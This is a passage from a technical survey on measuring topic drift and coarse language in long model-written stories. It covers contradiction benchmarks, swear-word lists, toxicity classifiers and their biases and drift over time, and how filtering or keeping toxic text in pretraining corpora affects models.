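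Stopping early should help if errors come late. Meta's LLaMa2-70B, a base model, normally wrote 44 facts per biography and got 44.6% of them right. Ending the text as soon as the end token was among the ten most likely next tokens raised accuracy to 70.3%, but left about five facts per biography and 19% of the correct ones. Another method, which needed more computation, compared each biography with three other attempts at it and stopped when they became inconsistent. It reached almost the same accuracy and kept 35% of the correct facts. Even stopping at the exact drift point, which requires knowing which facts are correct, would give 81.7% accuracy and lose 58% of the correct facts.

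Choosing the best of five versions of each sentence raised accuracy less, to 53.3%, but hardly shortened the text. That makes it more promising for fiction, because a story cut off where it starts to drift has no ending, while a biography can end after almost any sentence.

### Contradictions in long stories

Recent tests of long stories mostly check for contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models, mostly instruction-tuned, 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to search the stories for 19 types of error. Most are contradictions, such as a character whose green eyes turn brown or a journey with two different durations. The type closest to topic drift is the abandoned plot element, an important object or mystery that the story drops. The errors also include shifts of tone and style, which are not contradictions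 and could include a formal narrator suddenly swearing.

The checker compares the later part of a story against the earlier part, so it doesn't test whether the story fits its prompt. If the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse, a consistent story about a divorce could still get a perfect score. A story that stays on the lighthouse could score badly because a character's boat keeps changing color.

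Long stories have more room for errors, so the researchers divide the number of errors by the length:

$$\text{consistency error density}=\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{words}/10{,}000}$$

Each model's score is the average of this measure over all its stories. GPT-5 did best, at 0.113, with about one detected error in every eleven stories. MiniMax-M1 did worst among the general-purpose models, at 3.4. Error counts rose roughly in proportion to length, which suggests that models contradict themselves at a fairly steady rate rather than much more often near the end.

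These figures are probably too low, because the checker found only 55% of 1,000 planted errors in a test. Two professional web novelists found at most 17%, but they may not have read closely, since they were paid a dollar a story and finished 200 stories in two days. Ordinary readers would probably miss many of these contradictions, though a change of subject is easier to notice.

In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same measure to test a writing method that checks each scene before starting the next, with only 20 stories per setting. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus and a minimum length of 3,000 words, they report that the method cut the error density by 79%, from 0.166 to 0.035. The averages for the separate tasks imply that there was one error without the method and one with it. The first was in a story of about 3,000 words and the second in one of about 14,000, so the second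 counted for much less. Dividing total errors by total words gives a reduction of about a third, and even that could be due to chance with so few errors.

The density can fall as text gets longer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote without the method, the density fell from 0.97 at 3,000 words to 0.37 at 12,000.

### Scores by position, compared with human stories

Drift is a change between parts of a text, so an average score for the whole text can't show it. Researchers should divide each story into passages of equal length, score each passage against the prompt, and report the scores by position. They should do the same for human-written stories of the same length. If the scores fall faster in the models' stories than in the human ones, that is evidence of drift beyond the normal movement of a plot.

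One way to get comparable stories is to have models continue the first sentences of human-written books, as in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026). This produced 8,000 stories, with average lengths from 6,500 to 9,400 words depending on the model. Each chapter had its own prompt, so the researchers also grouped passages by their position within a chapter to check whether every chapter began like a new story. A study of drift would need the same check, because a fresh prompt can bring a story back to its subject. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports scores by position for both human-written and model-written stories, but the scores measure plot originality rather than topic drift.

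Comparing with human writing matters because good fiction moves between topics. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), human stories averaged about five topics each in one collection and seven in another. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that human stories based on film images were less predictable than model-written ones but scored higher for coherence.

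## Measuring coarse language

Swear words are easy to find in a text, but it is hard to decide whether a given word is coarse in its sentence. Researchers use word lists, trained classifiers, and human or model judges, and each method produces different errors.

### Word lists

A word-list program searches a text for words on a list and returns the matches and their positions. Gehman and colleagues used a public list of profanity and slurs. Jain, Kumar and colleagues note in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) that the makers of mC4, a multilingual web corpus, used the same list to remove pages.

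A count of swear words depends on what the counting program treats as a match. If it searches for strings of letters, it finds one swear word in "Scunthorpe", an English town, and another in "cockpit". If it accepts only whole words, it skips both, but it also misses "sh1t" and "f\*\*k" unless its word list includes those spellings. Vals AI's count for Inkling 2 Small left out such censored forms.

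A word list also takes no account of who is speaking or why. It counts "shit" once whether the word comes from the narrator, a docker in a crime novel or a quoted court transcript. This is enough to measure how much swearing a text contains, but not whether the swearing suits the text. Words whose meaning depends on the speaker are a bigger problem. "Queer" can be an insult or a name people proudly use for themselves, and "fanny" is mild in American English but crude in British English. The great advantage of a list is that it will still give the same count for the same text next year.

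### Trained classifiers

Classifiers such as Perspective learn from comments that people have labelled. Perspective takes a short text and returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, profanity and several other qualities. It receives no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service.

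Because classifiers learn from whole comments, they can recognize insults that contain no listed word, but disguised spellings remain a problem. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* describes tests in which an older version of Perspective struggled with words that had missing characters. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026), a newer version works on characters instead of fixed tokens, which should help. Cut-off words can also cause false alarms. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) notes that cutting off a sample after a fixed number of tokens can turn its last word from "assembly" into "ass".

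Classifiers often score text as toxic because it contains a particular word, even when it attacks no one. In early tests by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English too often, and classified replies condemning hate speech as hateful. A character who speaks African-American English might therefore raise a story's score without swearing. Nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the cause, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training comments.

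The score itself is easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted the scale on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a collection, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 4% of the texts in a real collection are toxic, the odds become

$$9 \times \frac{0.04}{0.96} = 0.375$$

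which is a probability of about 27%.

Detoxify is the most popular open alternative to Perspective. Researchers can download it and keep using the same version. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and was trained on three sets of comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. This is a bigger problem for detecting abuse than for measuring coarse language, which should include friendly swearing.

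Researchers must also choose a threshold. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists a usual threshold of 0.6 for one version of Detoxify and 0.5 for two other classifiers that were trained on some of the same comments. If a text scored 0.55 on all three, that version of Detoxify would pass it and the others would flag it.

### Human and model judges

A judge can receive the whole scene, the original request and a description of the intended readers. It can return a score, a label or a list of swear words with their speakers. Judges are therefore the only one of these tools that can distinguish a docker's swearing from a narrator's inappropriate swearing in a bedtime story.

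People disagree about what counts as toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of participants agreed that it was. Participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, with other factors held constant.

Agreement between people and classifiers may also be lower for text written by models. In RealToxicityPrompts, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 samples. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 samples, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the samples. Both sets are small, but lower agreement on model text makes sense because Perspective was trained on people's comments.

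Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with a model judge, Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2 to detect unsafe content. On English text, the two tools' scores correlated at 0.78. Perspective was better at detecting explicit toxicity, and Llama Guard was better at detecting subtler dangers, which have little to do with swearing. Dan and colleagues report that model judges adapt well to new tasks but can give poorly calibrated scores and misjudge the norms of other cultures. The judges' answers also depend on the definition in the prompt, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the prompt and settings.

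For long stories, a sensible compromise is to use a broad word list to find possible swear words, then have a judge check each one in context. This would still miss crude wording that contains no listed words.

### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

Classifiers score one text at a time, but a model can write many different texts from the same prompt. Suppose researchers take K samples for each prompt p in a set P. Let $y_{p,i}$ be the i-th sample and $t(y_{p,i})$ its toxicity score. Expected maximum toxicity averages the worst score for each prompt:

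$$\mathrm{EMT}_K=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\max_{1\le i\le K} t(y_{p,i})$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one sample that scores 0.5 or more:

$$\mathrm{TP}_K=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1\le i\le K} t(y_{p,i})\ge 0.5\right]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

In an invented example with two prompts, the four samples for one prompt score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and those for the other score 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. With all four samples, the maximums are 0.60 and 0.30, so expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.45. One of the prompts has a sample above 0.5, so toxicity probability is 50%. The table also shows the average results for smaller numbers of samples, chosen at random from the same four.

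| Samples per prompt | Average score | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 50% |

For the same model, neither expected maximum toxicity nor toxicity probability can fall as the number of samples grows, because an extra sample can raise the maximum score but never lower it. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity without a prompt was 0.44 in 25 samples and 0.65 in 100. Toxicity probability grows in the same way as the chance that a longer text contains any swearing. If samples are independent, the 1.6% chance per sample estimated earlier for GPT-2 gives a toxicity probability of 15% for 10 samples and 80% for 100. Comparisons between studies are therefore fair only when they use the same number of samples, of similar length. Toxicity probability also doesn't distinguish one toxic sample in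 25 from 25 in 25, which is a good reason to report the average score as well.

### Scoring a long text

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* warns that 20-token samples, the length used in RealToxicityPrompts, can provide too little context to judge, and reports that automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer samples. But these scores come from classifiers built for comments, and scoring a story of several thousand words causes different problems.

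Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, or about 80 English words, an undocumented limit. A story could therefore score as clean even if its characters swear heavily from the second page on. The limit may also weaken the evidence from Zhang and colleagues that GPT-4's 500-word answers were less toxic. If it applied to their test, the scores covered only about the first sixth of each long answer. It would also have cut short the repeated answers in their check on length.

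Splitting a text can change its toxicity score considerably. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored ten documents with Perspective, first whole and then in pieces, averaging the pieces' scores. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.085 whole, 0.205 in pieces of 2,000 characters and 0.243 in pieces of 5,000. Splitting also changed how the documents ranked by toxicity. A limit on input length would explain this, because the later parts of a long document would affect its score only after splitting. The researchers did not test that explanation.

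In *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023), adding a hashtag such as "#Juden" ("#Jews") to the end of a text usually raised its Perspective scores, but hardly changed them when the text was longer than 2,000 characters. Perspective may not have used the end of these longer texts, or the rest of the text may have diluted the hashtag's effect. Either way, a single swear word at the end of a long story might not affect its score.

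A classifier can score a long text in overlapping windows, but using the highest window score for the whole text makes false alarms more likely as length increases. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) describes this method for peer reviews, with windows of 510 tokens that each start 256 tokens after the last. A 5,000-word story has roughly 6,700 tokens and needs 26 windows. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean windows, and the errors are independent, a clean story of that length has a 23% chance of a false alarm. Overlapping windows probably share some errors, so the real figure would be lower. Averaging the window scores avoids the increase with length but can hide a single coarse page, so it's better to report the scores by position.

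### Rate, occurrence and position

Suppose Marta's story is 5,000 words long. A postcard from Scunthorpe arrives at word 200, and Marta sits in the cockpit of a yacht at word 900. An oar breaks at word 3,100, and she says "shit" five times over the next page. At word 4,600, her brother sends the message "f\*\*k the lamp".

| Counting method | Swear words | Rate per 1,000 words | Any swearing? | First occurrence |
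|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 6 | 1.2 | Yes | Word 3,100 |
| List, whole words only | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | Word 3,100 |
| List, any string of letters | 7 | 1.4 | Yes | Word 200 |

The rate helps compare stories of different lengths, and it changes only a little when the program makes a few mistakes. However, the overall rate doesn't show that the first half of the story is clean and the second half has 2.4 swear words per 1,000 words. The rate can also vary widely in very short texts, since one swear word in a 50-word message gives a rate of 20 per 1,000 words.

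Checking whether a text contains any swearing is the right test for a children's story. But the test gives the same result for one swear word as for sixty, and longer stories are more likely to fail it.

The position of the first swear word shows how long a text stays clean, but it is the most easily distorted of these measures. One false match can move it from word 3,100 to word 200. Stories without swearing have no first occurrence, and leaving them out makes models seem to start swearing earlier than they do. Researchers can instead take the stories that run to at least 2,000 words and have no swearing in the first 1,000, then report what share contain swearing before word 2,000. Repeating this for each later stretch would show whether the risk of a first swear word rises with length.

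### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) describe rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023, after it was first scored in 2020 or earlier. The number of openings rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (49% in the paper's prose). Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did. Profanity scores shifted about as much as toxicity scores.

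The updates also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had kept old scores for some models and added newer scores for others. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its 37 models, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, with first place being the least toxic. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same outputs. Its developers had compared it with older methods using scores copied from an earlier paper, and it looked worse against those methods after rescoring.

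Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring all texts together and recording the date. This will soon be impossible with Perspective, which Jigsaw will run only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores will allow comparisons with a successor, but they won't cover anything a model writes in 2027. For new work, the researchers recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions.

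### Languages other than English

PolygloToxicityPrompts extends the method of RealToxicityPrompts to 17 languages, with 25,000 openings in each, averaging about 400 tokens. Jain and colleagues tested 62 models on a smaller selection, taking ten continuations of up to 512 tokens for each opening. Base models had the highest average toxicity, at 0.281, and instruction-tuned models scored clearly lower.

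The multilingual models scored lowest in Russian and Dutch and high in Hindi and Czech. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged slightly lower in languages with plenty of training text (0.197) than in those with the least (0.216). Its chance of producing at least one toxic continuation among ten showed no steady trend.

Differences between languages may partly come from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Perspective's scores for German, by contrast, are too high. ISI's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* reports that researchers suspected words such as "die", which means "the" in German, and letters such as "ä", but neither accounted for the high scores.

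Jain and colleagues also used Perspective to help select the openings, taking equal numbers from four ranges of its toxicity score. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text, the German openings it rates as toxic are milder than the English ones, and the same bias affects the continuations' scores. Comparing two models in one language is therefore safer than comparing one model in two languages.

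Translating everything into English before scoring it isn't reliable, since Dan and colleagues warn that translation can add or hide toxic wording. Mixing languages in one text, or writing one language in another's alphabet, also makes detection harder. Dan and colleagues describe a more careful benchmark, RTP-LX, with labels from native speakers and openings in 28 languages that people adapted to each culture.

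### SweEval

*SweEval* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests swearing directly, but only when the user asks for it. Its 109 tasks, such as drafting an email or a sales pitch, cover positive and negative tones and formal and informal settings. Each prompt tells the model to include a particular swear word. With 25 words per language, there are 2,725 prompts for each of eight languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Gujarati. The instructions stay in English and only the swear word changes. In a second version, the swear words from the four Indian languages appear in the Latin alphabet.

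Patel and colleagues tested 13 now-old instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. They checked the answers by hand and counted an answer as harmful if it completed the task and contained swear words. All the models used English swear words less often than those from the Indian languages. Writing the Indian words in the Latin alphabet made the models use them more often. Llama models resisted swearing better than Mistral models did. The researchers suggest that the models recognize English swear words more easily because their training data contained more English, but they did not test this.

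SweEval measures whether models swear when asked, so its results can't show how often they would swear unprompted in a story. A low score doesn't always mean good judgment, because irrelevant answers count as harmless, and a model that can't write the requested email scores as well as one that writes it politely. Not every "harmful" answer is a fault in the sense used here either, since someone who wants a rude message to a friend has asked for coarse language.

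## Filtering and selecting the training data

Developers can change what a model writes by changing the corpus before training. They can filter it by removing unwanted text, or select from it by choosing how much of each kind of text to use. A web corpus has billions of pages, so developers automate nearly all these decisions, often with the same word lists and classifiers that researchers use to measure coarse language. Mistakes made by these tools affect what the model learns.

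### The steps of a filter

Filtering often starts with web addresses, because a program can check an address without processing the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes checking addresses against a blocklist of 4.6 million sites and scoring them by the suspicious words they contain, weighted by severity. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of OSCAR, uses a blocklist that schools use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries and covers some social networks as well as pornographic sites. Site blocklists need little computation, but they apply to whole sites, so they remove harmless posts on listed sites and keep coarse comments on unlisted ones, such as a newspaper's site.

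A word blocklist checks the text of a page, and C4's blocklist removed any page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without this step. The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, since a long page has more places for a listed word to appear. This is a drawback when training a model to write long stories, because the blocklist removes many examples of people staying on a subject for thousands of words.

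A classifier scores each page, and the developer removes pages that score above a chosen threshold. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, note that Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. The same threshold can also give very different results. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 at 0.5, whereas *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that only 0.6% of C4's documents score that high. Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 without the word blocklist, and their percentages seem to count text instead of pages, but a gap this large probably has other causes too, such as changes to Perspective.

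Finally, the developer decides how much to remove around each match. Suppose Marta's story is on a site for amateur fiction. Blocking the site loses every story on it, and removing the page loses 5,000 words because of six swear words. Cutting only the sentence "Shit, the lamp's out" keeps nearly everything, but if her brother then tells her to mind her language, his reply no longer makes sense. A model that trains on many such gaps might learn that sentences need not follow from each other.

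### How many harmless pages a filter removes

A classifier with a stricter threshold catches more coarse pages but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has a million pages, of which 2%, or 20,000, are coarse. A strict threshold might catch 90% of the coarse pages and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, while a lenient threshold might catch 60% and wrongly flag 0.5%.

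| Threshold | Coarse pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Harmless pages lost per coarse page removed | Coarse share of remaining pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 | 49,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| Lenient | 12,000 | 4,900 | 0.4 | 0.8% |

If b is the coarse share of the corpus, c the share of coarse pages the filter catches and f the share of harmless pages it wrongly flags, the number of harmless pages lost per coarse page removed is

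$$\frac{f\,(1-b)}{c\,b}$$

The result depends heavily on b, the share of pages that are coarse. If a site blocklist has already reduced that share to 0.5%, and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the strict threshold removes 11 harmless pages for each coarse one. Each filter in a series therefore tends to make the next one remove more harmless pages for each coarse one.

Even so, the strict threshold removes only 5% of all harmless pages. A developer with trillions of tokens could easily do without those pages if the errors were random, but filters usually remove a larger share of some kinds of harmless text than of others.

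### Less toxic output

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing one feature of the corpus at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they filtered C4 and the Pile at five Perspective thresholds and, separately, with C4's word blocklist. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic text. They gave the models openings from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts about gender, race and religion, and used Perspective to measure how toxic the output was. They then fine-tuned the models to recognize toxic language and to answer questions.

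The table gives their results for C4, as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
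| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Word blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | Not reported |
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Filtering reduced toxic output on both C4 and the Pile, and the classifier removed less text than the word list for a similar reduction. On C4, the classifier at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output by almost as much as the word list while removing 14% of the text instead of 21%. On the Pile, the word list removed 29% of the text for a 28% reduction, and the classifier removed 19% for a 27% reduction.

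*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used stricter thresholds. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained the paper's models, which had 1.4 billion weights, on C4 text already filtered with the word list. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 short samples is toxic.

| Corpus | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
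|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Even with the strictest filter, the model had a 41% chance of producing toxic text after a toxic opening. A base model trained on mostly clean text can still match the tone of a coarse passage, so filtering may prevent the first swear word in a long text more reliably than later ones.

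Both experiments used Perspective to filter the corpus and to score the output, so some of the improvement could come from suppressing text that Perspective scores highly, whether or not people find it toxic. The DeepMind researchers therefore collected at least three human ratings for each of 300 samples per setting. The average human toxicity rating also fell, which confirms that the improvement was real. But after strict filtering, people considered most of the samples with very high Perspective scores harmless. Of the strictest model's samples that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Reducing the scores further might therefore do little to make the text less offensive.

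The raters also judged whether each continuation matched its opening in topic and style. The filtered models' results were within 1% of the ordinary model's, so removing toxic pages had little effect on topic drift in these short texts.

### What the model loses

In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictest filter reduced models' ability to recognize toxicity by only 5.2% on average, but the drop varied widely between test sets. Scores fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on one set of deliberately difficult hate-speech examples and from 91.2 to 89.4 on a set of ordinary offensive posts. A model that has seen little abuse can still recognize obvious cases but has more trouble with disguised ones. This matters because some methods of controlling output rely on the model's own ability to detect toxic text.

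Very strict filtering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The DeepMind model trained on 22% of C4 predicted held-out text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on all of C4. Its penalty rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. This drop is worrying for long texts, which depend on using distant context. But some of the damage may come from having less text, and training on a random 22% of C4 would show how much.

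### Whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word blocklist removed a disproportionate share of text in African-American English and of text discussing LGBTQ+ identities. A list of sexual words matches a health leaflet or a coming-out story as readily as it matches pornography. African-American English was rare in C4 to begin with, at about 0.07% of documents.

Classifiers can cause the same problem. In the DeepMind experiments, filtering made the models worse at predicting all text, but the damage was greater for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. It was also greater for text about actresses than for text about actors. Among ethnic groups, it was greatest for text about Hispanic Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces similar damage from other methods to the data used to train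 toxicity classifiers, where toxic labels often coincide with African-American English or the names of minority groups. The classifiers therefore learn to treat the dialect or the name itself as a sign of toxicity.

Recent audits show that the effect depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of the mentions of every group compared. Filters that kept only text resembling a high-quality collection removed far more and reversed the difference between men and women. One that favored text like WebText removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those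 of Western women. These figures cover mentions of people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so they don't measure how the filters affect ordinary people's own writing.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters sentence by sentence. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates show which filter was responsible for the flagging, not how likely a sentence about a transgender person is to be removed from a corpus.

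Two annotators also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For example, the classifier used for the Dolma corpus had flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong. The annotators also weighed the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it. A sentence with a swear word can still be worth keeping, so their disagreement with the filters is partly about what a corpus should contain.

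Filtering also has benefits that these audits don't measure. Some of the text it removes is advertising for pornography, which is a poor model for almost any kind of writing. Members of groups targeted by slurs have the most to gain from a model that rarely produces them. Filtering also changes the weights, so its effect remains when someone runs a base model without an output filter. It might also reduce swearing in agents' reasoning text, though none of these experiments tested agents. A mild filter does little harm to performance. At a threshold of 0.9, Longpre and colleagues reduced toxic output by 9% and lost less than 1% on the other tests. A sensible developer would probably use a classifier with a mild threshold and check its error rates on different dialects, instead of removing every page that contains a listed word.

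### Leaving toxic text in

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers use pretraining to teach models to recognize toxicity and rely on later methods to prevent toxic output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text in the corpus makes those later methods work better.

Their reasoning starts with how a model represents ideas internally. A feature, such as toxicity, often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

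$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

This is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When a model has more features than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles. For N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. Li and colleagues found that a feature with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and that adding examples of it reduced the difference. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with the direction for something like heated argument, in which case suppressing one would weaken the other.

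They next trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on the same amount of C4 each time, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan to raise the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice. The extra posts made the models better at detecting toxicity, and simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations also became slightly more accurate.

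The table compares toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100, for models trained on the clean corpus and on the one containing 10% 4chan text. Steering means shifting the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

| Method used after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
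| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without further measures, the 4chan model was much more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic when both received the same treatment, whichever method was used. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction penalty on web text from 2.62 to 3.23. Fine-tuning on preferences was a better trade-off because it cut the toxicity score to 13.0 while raising the penalty only to 2.73.

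With steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and it declined above that. That figure may not apply to larger models or other corpora. C4 was unusually clean, and a typical web corpus already contains some toxic text, so the experiment is stronger evidence against very strict filtering than for adding 4chan posts. Including toxic text also makes the later training essential, for a model's reasoning text as well as its answers.

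### Changing the mix of subjects

Developers can also change how much of the corpus covers each subject. Longpre and colleagues tested this by removing one source at a time from the Pile and training a new model on the rest. Removing books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering scores by 2.7%. Removing the pages that Reddit users had linked to reduced toxic output by 5.2% and question-answering scores by 1.4%. Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, raised toxic output by 4.2%. The researchers trained only one model for each change, and one of the three toxicity tests had an error margin of about 15%, so differences this small could be due to chance.

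Still, books scored high for quality but had far more profane and sexual content than the Pile's other sources. The best source for good stories therefore makes it harder for a developer to keep the language clean. This may also help explain why a filter that favored text resembling Wikipedia and books increased toxic output in the same study. It can't be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output.

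None of these experiments measured what subjects the models wrote about, so the evidence that a different mix changes a model's default subjects is indirect. It comes from the pretraining loss and the differences between model families. A direct test would train the same model on two mixes and compare what the two versions write after openings like "Actually,". Changing the mix has more effect on which subjects a text is likely to drift to than on whether it drifts at all. For example, a model that writes about gardening more often than football could still wander off the subject of a story about a lighthouse.

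Today's training mixes can be very different from the open web. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a large model whose weights anyone can download. Code makes up 35.5% of its 23.8 trillion training tokens, English web text 35.0%, and science, technology, engineering and mathematics 23.9%. By comparison, software development made up just over 2% of the Common Crawl sample that Wettig and colleagues labelled. Reflection AI reached these proportions partly by repetition, using the average code token 2.3 times and the average English web token 1.5 times. A mix like this makes it more plausible that GPT-OSS's tendency to write about programming and mathematics comes from pretraining, though OpenAI's mix could be different.

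Quality filters can also change the mix of subjects, as FineWeb-Edu's did. Reflection AI calculated that a standard set of filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text in its mathematics, code and science collections. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and designed separate filters for each subject.

### Small corpora written for a purpose

A more radical approach is to write a new corpus. For *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To keep the models from producing much the same story repeatedly, each request included three randomly chosen words (a noun, a verb and an adjective) and sometimes a feature such as dialogue or a plot twist.

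Models with fewer than 10 million weights, far fewer than even GPT-2 has, learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs from this corpus. The corpus gave its developers close control over vocabulary and subject. A model trained on text without swear words has almost no basis for assigning them a noticeable probability, whatever happens in the story.

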